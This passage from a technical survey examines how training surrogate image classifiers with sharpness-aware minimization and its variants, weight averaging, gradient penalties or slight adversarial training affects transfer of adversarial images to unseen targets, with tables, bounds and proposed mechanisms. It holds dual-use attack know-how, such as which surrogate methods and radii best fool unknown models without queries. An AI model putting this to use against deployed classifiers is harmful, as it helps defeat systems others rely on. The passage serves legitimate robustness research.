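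In the later study's ImageNet results for individual targets, this averaged surrogate has a mean success rate of 38.7% at 4/255. That is nearly twice the figure for SWA, although large-radius SAM does better against all ten targets. The improvement over SWA fits the basin account, because the high learning rate was meant to let the weights leave the basin where training had ended. However, the averaged surrogate was also much flatter than the network it started from, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a new basin from the effect of flatness.

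An attacker can also average the weights that SAM passes through during training, a combination that Kaddour and colleagues call WASAM. They noticed that SAM's final weights often lie close to a steep side of their basin. On the line towards the ordinary solution, a small step one way gave about twice the loss of an equal step the other way. Averaging moved the weights away from the steep side and reduced the top eigenvalue on CIFAR-100 from 237 to 117.

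WASAM should therefore make an excellent surrogate if transfer depends mainly on flatness within a basin. Gubri and colleagues found that WASAM surrogates beat those from ordinary training, early stopping and SWA on both datasets, even at the default radius. But they show the success rates only as curves and leave WASAM out of their final comparison, so there are no published numbers for how WASAM compares with plain SAM.

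### Changing SAM's two steps

ASAM, or adaptive SAM, changes SAM's ascent step, and GSAM changes its descent step.

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts from a flaw in the definition of sharpness. In many networks, tripling the weights leading into a unit and dividing the weights leading out of it by three changes the sharpness within a ball of fixed radius, even though every output stays the same.

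Suppose, for example, that the loss depends only on the product w₁w₂ and rises with it at a slope of 1. The weights (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) give the same product, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (⅓, 3). An ascent step of length ρ therefore raises the loss by about 1.41ρ in the first case and 3.02ρ in the second. SAM treats the second network as more than twice as sharp, although both compute the same function.

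ASAM measures the change in each weight relative to the weight's own size. Its ball contains all shifts v with ‖T⁻¹v‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix. In the simplest version, the entries of T are the absolute values of the weights. In another, each weight in a convolution filter gets the length of the whole filter. The ascent step becomes

v = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

where g is the ordinary gradient. In the example, Tg is (1, 1) for both networks, so the loss rises by about 1.41ρ in both cases. ASAM shifts large weights further than small ones, and its radius is a relative quantity. This is why its default is 0.5 and not 0.05, and why a radius of 3 for ASAM isn't comparable with a radius of 3 for SAM.

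GSAM addresses a different problem. SAM minimizes the highest loss in the ball, and a sharp basin can still have a low highest loss if it is deep enough, as the two-basin example showed at the default radius. Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, therefore add a second aim, to reduce the sharpness alone, which is the gap between the highest loss in the ball and the loss at the current weights. (They call it the surrogate gap, but it has nothing to do with surrogate models.)

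The obvious approach is to add the gap to the loss as a penalty, but the gradients of the two terms can point in conflicting directions, and reducing the gap may then raise the highest loss. GSAM avoids this by splitting the ordinary gradient g into a part parallel to SAM's second gradient g′ and a part g⊥ at right angles to it. The update is

w ← w − η (g′ − α g⊥)

where α is a small constant. Moving along g⊥ raises the loss at the current weights but, to a first approximation, leaves the highest loss in the ball unchanged, so the gap shrinks. The split requires almost no computation beyond SAM's own two gradients.

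In the two-weight valley from the first section, with ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.15, the value Gubri and colleagues used, GSAM increases the ratio of the steep part of the update to the shallow part from 6.7 to 7.3, turning the update slightly further in the direction SAM had already turned it.

AGSAM combines ASAM's ascent step with GSAM's descent step. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with ASAM, GSAM and AGSAM, and all three beat early stopping and SWA on both datasets, even at the default radius. They report average transfer rates only for AGSAM.

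### Transfer rate against training cost

SAM's main drawback is that each update needs two gradients. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that these can't be computed in parallel, because the second depends on the first. Using SAM only at every k-th update, with ordinary training in between, would save time. They propose LookSAM, which also reuses part of SAM's extra computation in the updates in between.

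As Gubri and colleagues describe it, LookSAM computes a new ascent step at every fifth update and reuses it for the next four, so five updates need six gradients instead of the ten that SAM needs. LookSAM did not converge under their learning-rate schedule, so they ran full SAM for the first three epochs. Training therefore took slightly more than 1.2 times the computation of ordinary training.

The table gives average transfer rates over ten targets for ResNet-50 surrogates at 4/255. It also gives the number of forward and backward passes in training, relative to ordinary training. The three SAM methods use a large radius.

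| Training method | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Cost, ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 56.1 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Early stopping | 20.0 | 70.2 | ×0.77 | ×0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8 | 60.3 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 |
| LookSAM | 34.9 | 77.5 | ×1.23 | ×1.22 |
| SAM | 48.8 | 85.5 | ×2 | ×2 |
| AGSAM | 53.1 | 85.7 | ×2 | ×2 |

AGSAM has the highest rate on both datasets, but its lead over plain SAM on CIFAR-10 is only 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful. Its lead on ImageNet is larger, at 4.4 points, but probably comes from a single training run. Without results for individual targets, there is no way to tell whether AGSAM helps against all of them or just a few. Most of the benefit comes from SAM with a large radius rather than from the refinements.

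LookSAM ranks in the middle of the table, but it needs less than a quarter of SAM's extra computation. It achieves 17 of the 31 points that SAM gains over ordinary training on ImageNet, and 21 of the 29 points on CIFAR-10. Its CIFAR-10 rate is about the same as that of full SAM at the default radius (77.3%).

Gubri and colleagues suspect that LookSAM gains so little from a larger radius because a large radius needs a more refined update. A likely reason is that the weights and the batch of images have both changed by the fifth update, so the stored shift may no longer point uphill, and a long step in the wrong direction does more harm than a short one.

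On ImageNet, the surrogate averaged at a high learning rate has a slightly higher mean rate (38.7%) than LookSAM, but the cost comparison omits it. It needs only five to ten epochs of training beyond a finished model, which an attacker may be able to download.

None of the training compute figures include the search for a good setting. Tuning the radius on CIFAR-10 meant training surrogates at various radii, which takes far more compute than training the final one. An attacker who adopts the published radius needs the doubled compute only once, since the same surrogate can produce any number of adversarial images.

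### Penalizing the weight gradient directly

SAM reduces sharpness indirectly, through a gradient at shifted weights. Explicit gradient regularization (ER) adds a penalty to the training loss instead:

L_ER(w) = L(w) + (μ/2) ‖∇L(w)‖²

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large where the loss changes sharply with the weights, so training should favor flatter regions. Minimizing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes at least one more backward pass per update, so ER isn't a low-compute substitute for SAM.

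ER and SAM are closely related. If g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, ER descends along g + μHg. For a small radius, SAM's second gradient is approximately g + (ρ/‖g‖)Hg, so its correction points in the same direction as ER's. But the factor multiplying Hg is constant in ER and grows in SAM as the gradient shrinks, so SAM's correction, unlike ER's, does not fade near a minimum. With a large radius, the approximation becomes unreliable because SAM uses the gradient at a more distant point, where it may differ considerably from what the local curvature predicts.

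Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, training three ResNet-18 surrogates with each method from different random seeds. Transfer rates at 4/255, with error bars, were as follows.

| Target | Ordinary training (%) | ER (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.3 ± 2.9 | 64.9 ± 3.3 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| VGG16 | 42.3 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 1.9 | 64.3 ± 2.1 |
| Inception v3 | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 54.2 ± 6.7 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |
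| DenseNet-121 | 70.7 ± 2.0 | 62.8 ± 10.9 | 88.5 ± 0.4 |

SAM beats ER by 11 to 26 points. ER improves on ordinary training by about 10 points against two of the targets, makes almost no difference against Inception v3, and does worse against DenseNet-121. On ImageNette, ER improves on ordinary training against every target at this budget, but always by less than SAM does.

ER's results also vary much more between seeds than SAM's. Against DenseNet-121, its error bar is more than 25 times as wide. In targeted attacks on the same network at 16/255, ER reached 76.6 ± 16.7% and SAM 99.5 ± 0.2%. This is a serious problem under the no-query rule, because an attacker who trains a single surrogate can't test it on the target to see whether the seed was a good one.

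Zhang and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced strengths of each penalty and report transfer rates for one, so a better choice of μ might narrow the gap, and the comparison does not prove that ER is inherently inferior. Still, the two methods gave very different surrogates, even though both aim for flat weights and are nearly equivalent in theory for small radii. How a method flattens the weights evidently matters a great deal.

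### Slight adversarial training

The strongest alternative to SAM perturbs the training images instead of the weights. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, proposed training surrogates adversarially on very slightly altered images. The changes must be small because stronger adversarial training makes transfer worse again.

For ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues used Springer and colleagues' model, which was trained on images altered by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that is less than a tenth of one intensity level per pixel value, about a sixtieth of the budget in the later attack. For CIFAR-10, they trained a new surrogate with a limit of 0.025. This method belongs in the comparison partly because earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks were flatter in their weights than ordinary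 ones.

Slight adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because each step of altering the images needs its own gradient. Counting the weight update, the ImageNet model took four times as much compute, with three such steps per update, and the CIFAR-10 model took eight times as much, with seven. On CIFAR-10, the method did much worse than large-radius SAM, 62.5% against 85.5% at 4/255. On ImageNet, it did slightly better on average, 49.7% against 48.8%.

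This near-tie conceals large differences between targets, as the ImageNet results at 4/255 show.

| Target | Large-radius SAM (%) | Slight adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 73.3 | 66.8 |
| WideResNet-50 | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| VGG19 | 58.2 | 48.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Inception v1 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Inception v3 | 20.5 | 40.8 |
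| ViT-B (transformer) | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 8.2 | 16.8 |

SAM beats slight adversarial training on VGG19 and on all four targets from the ResNet family, to which the surrogate also belongs. It does much worse on both Inception networks and both transformers. On average, SAM leads by about 8 points on the ResNet family and trails by about 8 on the other six targets. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many ResNets the researchers included, and with fewer of them slight adversarial training would have clearly won.

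Which method has the higher mean success rate also depends on the budget. At 2/255, SAM leads slight adversarial training by 25.2% to 17.9%, but at 8/255 it trails by 69.0% to 76.6%. SAM still does better against the same five targets at 8/255, but most of its leads shrink to a few points or less because both surrogates fool the ResNets nearly every time. Against ViT-B, slight adversarial training succeeds about four times as often (38.5% against 9.1%).

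Zhang and colleagues found much the same on ImageNette, using ResNet-50 surrogates fine-tuned from ImageNet models. At 8/255, SAM did better than adversarial training against VGG16 (58.7% vs. 52.1%) and DenseNet-121 (72.8% vs. 68.7%), but much worse against MobileNetV2 (42.3% vs. 59.3%). At 16/255, adversarial training did better against all four targets. They trained their own surrogates and attacked different models, so this is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Springer and colleagues' network.

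SAM's advantage can persist when the target's architecture differs from the surrogate's. SAM won by 10 points with VGG19 as the target, although VGG19 lacks the shortcut connections that define a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat slight adversarial training against every target, including Inception v3, by 87.3% to 57.9%.

The difference may lie in how the targets were trained. The CIFAR-10 targets share the ordinary surrogate's training settings, but the pretrained ImageNet models that resist attacks from SAM-trained surrogates may differ from the surrogate in training as well as in design. Separating the effects of training and design would require training an Inception network and a transformer on ImageNet with the surrogate's settings, as far as possible, and attacking them.

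The CIFAR-10 comparison may also be somewhat unfair to slight adversarial training, because Gubri and colleagues tuned SAM's radius for transfer on that dataset but took the strength of the adversarial training from Springer and colleagues without retuning it. Uneven tuning is unlikely to account for the whole gap, though, since Zhang and colleagues also found that SAM beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, by 14 to 23 points depending on the target.

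Large-radius SAM is better than slight adversarial training against a ResNet and takes half as much computation to train on ImageNet. Slight adversarial training is the safer choice against an unknown ImageNet model, since its worst result at 4/255 is 16.8%, compared with 4.0% for SAM. AGSAM's average of 53.1% is higher than either method's, but it may not be safer against an unknown model, because the gain could come entirely from the ResNets.

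## Theory linking a flat surrogate to transfer

SAM and competing methods act on a surrogate's weights, but an adversarial image transfers because two networks respond alike to a change in pixels. An explanation of why flat weights help an attacker must therefore link flat weights to some property of the surrogate in image space, and then link that property to the transfer rate. Zhang and colleagues address the second link with a theorem about input smoothness and gradient similarity. Four proposals address the first link, ranging from a proof about a simplified case to an admitted guess.

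### Defining smoothness and similarity

Let F be the surrogate and G the target, with losses ℓ_F(x, y) and ℓ_G(x, y) on an image x with correct label y. The input Hessian of F is the Hessian of ℓ_F with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. Zhang and colleagues define the input smoothness of F as the average of this Hessian's top eigenvalue over the data, which they estimate from a sample of training images. Low values mean a smooth model. Their theorem instead uses the largest top eigenvalue over the data, written σ̄_F here.

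Gradient similarity at an image is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients:

S(x, y) = ∇ₓℓ_F · ∇ₓℓ_G / ( ‖∇ₓℓ_F‖ ‖∇ₓℓ_G‖ )

The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Measured values are averages over images, but the theorem again uses the worst case, the lowest similarity at any image, written S_min here.

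Both definitions adapt earlier ones from *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used a stricter notion of smoothness. In *TRS*, the constant β limits how much the gradient can differ between any two points of the input space, relative to the distance between them, for any label. *TRS* also takes the lowest similarity over every possible input, including images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues consider only real images, which makes both quantities measurable.

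The narrower definition leaves a small gap in the theorem's proof, which requires a limit on curvature at points between the clean image and the altered one, not just at clean images. No finite β satisfies the stricter definition for most of the networks in these experiments, because they use ReLU units, whose gradient jumps at zero. Strictly speaking, neither version of the theorem applies to these networks.

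Neither definition involves the surrogate's weights, so two surrogates that compute the same function have the same smoothness and the same similarity to any target, even if one is flatter in weight space than the other.

### The lower bound

The theorem limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Both papers call this limit ε, but we call it r here to distinguish it from the per-pixel budget. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, a per-pixel budget of 4/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.87.

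Zhang and colleagues have corrected an error in their original proof, and the result now has the same form as the bound that Yang and colleagues proved for untargeted attacks:

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [r(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (r − c_G) − [r(1 − α) / (r − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

Transfer here has Zhang and colleagues' stricter meaning, so the altered image must fool both models. The terms are as follows.

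- The fooling probability, 1 − α, is the minimum chance that the altered image fools the surrogate itself. An attack that fails on the surrogate doesn't count as a transfer, so a low value reduces the bound directly.
- The natural errors, γ_F and γ_G, are the two models' error rates on clean images. With accuracies around 95%, they cost about 0.1 together.
- The surrogate's smoothness enters only through c_F, which is a distance. Any perturbation that fools the surrogate must move the image at least c_F along the surrogate's gradient.
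- The target's smoothness enters through c_G, also a distance. Any perturbation that moves the image at least c_G along the target's gradient is certain to fool the target.
- The similarity enters through √(2 − 2S_min), which is the distance between the tips of two unit vectors whose cosine is S_min.

The two distances have similar formulas. Let m_F be the lowest loss that the surrogate assigns to any wrong class at the altered image, and let m_G be the same for the target. Then

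c_F = min over images of [m_F − ℓ_F(x, y) − σ̄_F r²/2] / ‖∇ₓℓ_F(x, y)‖

c_G = max over images of [m_G − ℓ_G(x, y) + σ̄_G r²/2] / ‖∇ₓℓ_G(x, y)‖

The term σ̄_F r²/2 is the most that curvature can add to the surrogate's loss within the budget. Doubling the budget quadruples this term but only doubles what the gradient can contribute. When the term is small, an attack has to make substantial progress along the gradient to succeed. A smoother surrogate therefore has a larger c_F, which raises the bound. Zhang and colleagues infer that smoother models may make better surrogates.

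### How the proof works

The proof uses progress along the surrogate's gradient to establish progress along the target's gradient. Let u_F and u_G be the two gradients scaled to length 1, and let δ be the perturbation.

1. Transfer requires four things to happen together, namely two correct answers on the clean image and two wrong ones on the altered image. The chance of all four is at least 1 minus the chances that each one fails. Three of these are γ_F, γ_G and at most α, so only the chance that the target survives the attack remains.
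2. A second-order expansion of the surrogate's loss shows that the attack can fool the surrogate only if δ · u_F is at least c_F. This happens with probability at least 1 − α.
3. The dot products of δ with u_F and with u_G differ by at most r√(2 − 2S_min), because δ is at most r long and the unit vectors are at most √(2 − 2S_min) apart. So δ · u_G is at least c_F − r√(2 − 2S_min) with the same probability. In the remaining cases it is at least −r.
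4. These two facts give a minimum for the average of δ · u_G.
5. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its maximum when its average is high, then limits how often δ · u_G is less than c_G. Only in those cases can the target survive.

Step 5 divides by r − c_G, so c_G must be smaller than r. If any image requires a longer step than the budget allows before success against the target is certain, the theorem gives no guarantee.

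### Testing the bound with numbers

Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.141 between ordinarily trained ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10, which means their gradients are about 82 degrees apart. Even if S_min were as high as this average, √(2 − 2S_min) would be 1.31, and a lower bound on a probability is useless once the terms subtracted from 1 total more than 1.

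Whether they do depends on the coefficient of the square root, which is near 1 when α and c_G are near 0. In practice, the coefficient can hardly be smaller than this for an attack that nearly always fools the surrogate. If the target gives the correct class of a clean image a probability above one half, and the attack fails to fool the target on this image, then every wrong class has a probability of at most one half at the altered image. m_G therefore exceeds the loss on the clean image, and a single such image among thousands is enough to make c_G positive. Also, c_F can't exceed r, since no perturbation can move further along a gradient than its own length. With no natural errors and an attack that always fools the surrogate, the bound is then less than 1 − √(2 − 2S_min).

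| S_min | Angle | √(2 − 2S_min) | Ceiling on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.141 | 82° | 1.31 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The bound can't guarantee any transfer unless the similarity exceeds 0.5 at every image. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison between these two architectures, no training method reached an average similarity of 0.25. Yet the transfer rate from the ordinary surrogate to VGG16 was 42.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

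The theorem gives no guarantee even when the target is the surrogate itself, with no natural errors and an attack that always succeeds. The similarity is then exactly 1 and every adversarial image transfers, but the bound reduces to (c_F − c_G) / (r − c_G), which is zero or negative because c_F is a minimum and c_G is a maximum of nearly the same quantity.

A strong attack makes the problem worse because it can make c_F negative. Suppose the surrogate gives an image's correct class a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.010, and after the attack gives a wrong class 99.9%, so m_F is 0.001. The numerator of c_F is then negative even before the curvature term is subtracted. One such image makes c_F negative, and the bound is then below zero whatever the similarity, unless c_G is also negative. Both papers simplify the bound to C − k√(1 − S_min) and describe C and k as positive. But when c_G,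 α and the natural errors are close to 0, C is about c_F/r, which is negative here.

Much of the looseness comes from step 3, which assumes the worst possible direction for the perturbation. An attack that takes one step of length r along the surrogate's gradient moves exactly r times the similarity, or 0.141r, along the target's gradient. Step 3 guarantees only r − 1.31r, or −0.31r, which is negative even though the attack makes progress.

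Progress of 0.141r is much more than a random step would typically make, since two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The step will transfer if moving a seventh of the budget along the target's own gradient would fool the target. This linear estimate explains frequent transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients much better than the theorem does.

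### What the bound can still do

The theorem is still useful for identifying the quantities that matter, and Zhang and colleagues use it this way. They keep the surrogates reasonably accurate, use an attack that nearly always succeeds against them, and study how transfer varies with smoothness and similarity. The argument also suggests how smoothness and similarity work together. Similarity describes the gradients at the clean image, but the attack moves away from that image and recomputes the surrogate's gradient as it goes. After the attack has moved a distance s, the surrogate's gradient has changed by at most about σ̄_F s, so any initial agreement with the target's gradient lasts longer if the surrogate is smooth.

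However, a larger lower bound doesn't imply a higher transfer rate, any more than a higher minimum wage implies a higher average wage. Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound, and it falls as the models become smoother:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − rB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βr²]

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, B is the greatest length of either gradient, S_max is the highest gradient similarity at any input, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model assigns to a wrong class on a clean image. The bound holds only for perturbations small enough to keep the denominator positive. Smoothness thus raises the lower bound on transfer and lowers the upper bound. Together the bounds imply that transfer depends more closely on gradient similarity when models are smooth. This is weaker than the claim that smooth surrogates transfer better.

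Yang and colleagues use smoothness for defence. They train several networks together, penalizing both large input gradients and similarity between the networks' gradients, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. The similarity penalty alone gave no protection against a 50-step BIM attack on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 0.01, and the ensemble classified 0.0% of images correctly. Adding a penalty on gradients at the training images raised this to 17.1%, and penalizing the largest gradients near those images instead raised it to 50.6%. Some of the improvement must come from each network becoming harder to fool by itself.

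Zhang and colleagues apply similar penalties to a surrogate, for the opposite purpose. The two uses are compatible because an attacker smooths only the surrogate, which leaves the target as fragile as before, and doesn't push the surrogate's gradients away from the target's.

### From weight gradients to input gradients

If a network's output changes little when its weights change, it should also change little when its input changes, and this is the most direct link between flat weights and image space. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Dherin and colleagues (2022) that pressure towards small weight gradients also pushes input gradients to be small.

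The reason is easy to see in a fully connected first layer, which computes z = Wx. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is d xᵀ, which has length ‖d‖‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the image is Wᵀd, which is at most ‖W‖‖d‖ long, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Therefore

‖∇ₓℓ‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W ℓ‖

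If the weight gradient at an image is small and the first layer's weights aren't too large, the input gradient must be small too.

This inequality is exact, but it is not enough to support the flatness explanation because it applies to one image at a time, while training uses the average gradient over a batch. The gradients of different images can cancel, so the average can be small even when each gradient is large.

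It also limits the size of the input gradient, not the curvature. To get from the gradient to the curvature, Zhang and colleagues approximate the input Hessian by the outer product of the gradient with itself, whose top eigenvalue is the gradient's squared length. This approximation can fail badly, for example at the bottom of a narrow valley, where the gradient is zero but the curvature is large.

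Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect experimentally, but they call it marginal and unstable. Training with SAM or with a penalty on the weight gradient generally made surrogates smoother, but much less than a direct penalty on input gradients did, particularly on CIFAR-10. The carry-over is therefore proved for the size of gradients, while for smoothness there is only experimental evidence of a weak effect. The carry-over can't be the main reason SAM succeeds on CIFAR-10, because SAM surrogates usually transferred better there than much smoother ones.

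### SAM and adversarial training

Adversarial training penalizes input curvature in the same form that SAM penalizes weight curvature. If an image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of length r raises the loss by about ½r² times the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes that SAM gives some of the robustness of adversarial training. The paper is from a different group than the transfer theorem. It compares the two methods' perturbations in a single linear layer. Adversarial training perturbs the image x by δ, which changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx + Wδ, while SAM perturbs the weights W by V, which changes it to Wx + Vx. If the later layers are robust to one kind of change, they may also be robust to the other.

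For a single image x, a shift V in a layer's weights W can change the layer's output exactly as an input perturbation δ does. The smallest shift satisfying Vx = Wδ has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 30, and a budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation of length up to 0.87. If the layer stretches no vector more than threefold, a weight shift of less than 0.09 reproduces the attack's full effect on that layer's output. Such a shift is well inside SAM's ball at a radius of 0.4, but not always inside the default ball of radius 0.05.

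SAM protects against adversarial changes to the input less than this explanation of the large radius suggests. SAM looks for one weight shift that harms the whole batch, but reproducing the attack on each image requires a different shift. Convolutional layers also reuse the same weights across the image, so shifting those weights can't reproduce every attack.

Zhang, He and colleagues prove a relation only for a toy problem. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p and is too large for a small perturbation to flip. The other n features are noisy, with an average of ηy for some small η, so they are useful together but easy to change. A linear classifier's robustness depends on how much weight it gives the reliable feature relative to the total weight of the noisy ones. After ordinary training, this ratio is

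W* = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with perturbations of size a, smaller than η, multiplies the ratio by η/(η − a). SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ². In this toy problem, SAM therefore raises the ratio by 11% at a radius of 0.4 and by only 0.2% at 0.05. Adversarial training achieves the same 11% with a perturbation about a tenth the size of η. The effect of SAM grows with the square of the radius, which is consistent with the results for large-radius SAM, but a radius in a linear classifier isn't comparable with one in a ResNet. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not carry over directly to deep networks.

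Their experiments show that SAM makes deep networks harder to fool. In one comparison, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 3.4% with ordinary training to 25.4% with SAM, while accuracy on clean images rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 52.4% or 57.5% under attack, depending on the type of perturbation, but its clean accuracy fell to 58.3% or 64.2%.

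They attribute SAM's robustness to its learning more robust features. If this is right, an attack on a SAM surrogate has to alter patterns that other networks probably also rely on, so it should transfer well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a different account in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They distinguish attacks that manipulate brittle but predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights.

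To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and measure how much the adversarial image changes the copies' average output. If it changes that output about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would, the attack alters shared features. If it hardly changes the output, the attack exploits a bug. On ordinary networks, weak attacks exploited many bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered predictive features.

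Bugs are also fragile under small image changes. Crawford and colleagues deliberately created images that wouldn't transfer to the copies, then applied the small rotations, crops and colour changes used in training. About 86% went back to their original class, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's chosen class about 95% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that SAM protects specifically against bugs, and they dispute that it works by teaching robust features. Their account gives a good reason to expect attacks made on SAM surrogates to transfer well. Such a surrogate has fewer blind spots of its own to exploit, so a successful attack on it must use patterns that other networks share. This also explains how a surrogate can be harder to fool yet yield images that are better at fooling other networks.

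Applying the results of these experiments to transfer attacks still requires an inference. The copies in the experiments share the attacked network's architecture and training method, so copies of a SAM network are also trained with SAM. An attacker usually faces an ordinarily trained target, often with a different architecture from the surrogate's. Experiments show that SAM alone gives some robustness, but its relation to adversarial training has been proved only in a toy problem, and the reason it should help transfer is still a conjecture.

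### One model in place of many

Attackers have long known that images crafted against several surrogates at once transfer better than images crafted against one. Bayesian training is one way to get several surrogates, because it learns a distribution of weights that fit the data instead of a single best set. Möllenhoff and Khan (2023) proved that SAM's objective is a relaxation of a Bayesian one, meaning an easier problem used in its place. Zhang and colleagues suggest on this basis that attacking one SAM surrogate may resemble attacking an ensemble.

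A Bayesian objective favors weights whose loss stays low on average under random shifts, whereas SAM uses the loss under the worst shift. The two are connected because if the worst loss within a ball is low, the average loss within it must be low too.

The attack, however, uses the surrogate's input gradient, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that one model's gradient resembles the ensemble's. Suppose that random shifts v change each weight independently, with an average of zero and a small standard deviation s. To second order,

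average of ∇ₓℓ(w + v) ≈ ∇ₓℓ(w) + (s²/2) ∇ₓ tr H_w(x)

where H_w(x) is the weight Hessian of the loss at image x and tr is its trace. The single model's gradient matches the ensemble's only if the trace barely changes as the image changes. SAM pushes sharpness down on the training images, but nothing in its objective controls how sharpness varies around each image.

The theorem about SAM's objective is proved, but Zhang and colleagues call its application to transfer intuitive and speculative. In support, they report that the gradients of SAM surrogates align better than those of ordinary surrogates with the gradients of models trained in many different ways, as an ensemble's might. A network with fewer weaknesses that other models don't share could also show this pattern.

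### Mismatch between loss surfaces

Gubri and colleagues proposed another mechanism in their 2022 work on surrogates averaged at a high learning rate. The attacker climbs the surrogate's loss surface, but the target's surface differs somewhat, so the point where the attack ends may not have high loss on the target. This mismatch matters less on a broad peak than on a narrow one.

An attack that reaches a lower loss on its surrogate can still reach a higher loss on the target if it ends at a broader peak. Suppose that an attack on one surrogate ends at a narrow peak with a loss of 5, which falls to 5 − 10u² at a distance u from the peak. An attack on another surrogate ends at a broad peak with a loss of 4, which falls to 4 − u². If the target's loss surface has the same shape as the surrogate's in each case but is shifted half a unit to one side, the first attack has a loss of 2.5 on the target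 and the second has a loss of 3.75.

The argument is about the breadth of peaks in image space. Some later attacks search for broad peaks directly, without retraining the surrogate. Explaining SAM would also require showing that flat weights produce broad peaks around adversarial images, which the inequality for the first layer doesn't establish. The surrogate averaged at a high learning rate is flat and has a high transfer rate, which fits this proposal but also fits the other three.

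### Whether sharpness is the cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) object to explanations based on sharpness because common measures of it change under rescaling and poorly predict accuracy on new data. The rescaling objection is even more serious for transfer than for accuracy.

Raw sharpness can't determine transfer, because the kind of rescaling that motivated ASAM can make a surrogate look much sharper without changing its outputs or input gradients. The attack would produce exactly the same adversarial images, so their transfer rate would also be the same.

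Sharpness may still help compare networks with the same architecture and similar training, because their weights probably have similar scales. Measures that account for the size of the weights, such as ASAM's, are also unaffected by the simplest rescalings. But the flatness explanation then depends on choosing the right measure, and nobody has established which one, if any, tracks transfer across radii.

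Sharpness has predicted accuracy poorly, but this matters less here because accuracy and transfer are different. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate heavily on images mixed from pairs of training images, and it reached 96.1% test accuracy, against 94.4% for ordinary training. Yet adversarial images made with it fooled a ResNet-50 target only 18.5% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary surrogate. A measure could therefore fail to predict accuracy and still predict transfer. However, flatness became popular as an explanation of accuracy, so doubts about that explanation remove one reason to expect flatness to explain transfer.

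Wen and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, that SAM does more than reduce sharpness. Even if SAM surrogates are flatter and transfer better, another effect of SAM may explain the transfer. The results for weight averaging and the weight-gradient penalty also suggest this, since both methods aim for flat weights but give less transfer than SAM.

These objections weaken the claim that flat weights cause better transfer, but they do not affect the finding about large-radius SAM, which rests on measured transfer rates and not on a theory of flatness. Whatever improves a SAM surrogate must change the function it computes, and therefore the input gradients that the attack follows. Flat weights may contribute to that change or only accompany it.

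A direct test would compare how well surrogates trained with SAM, weight averaging and gradient penalties transfer when they are equally sharp by a measure unaffected by weight rescaling. If the SAM surrogates still transferred better, flatness could not be the main explanation.

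## Measurements of smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues measured the input smoothness of surrogates trained in ten ways and the similarity of their gradients to the targets' gradients, and compared both with transfer rates. On CIFAR-10, SAM made surrogates only modestly smoother, but it brought their gradients closer to those of an ordinary target than any other single method did.

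### The models and the two measures

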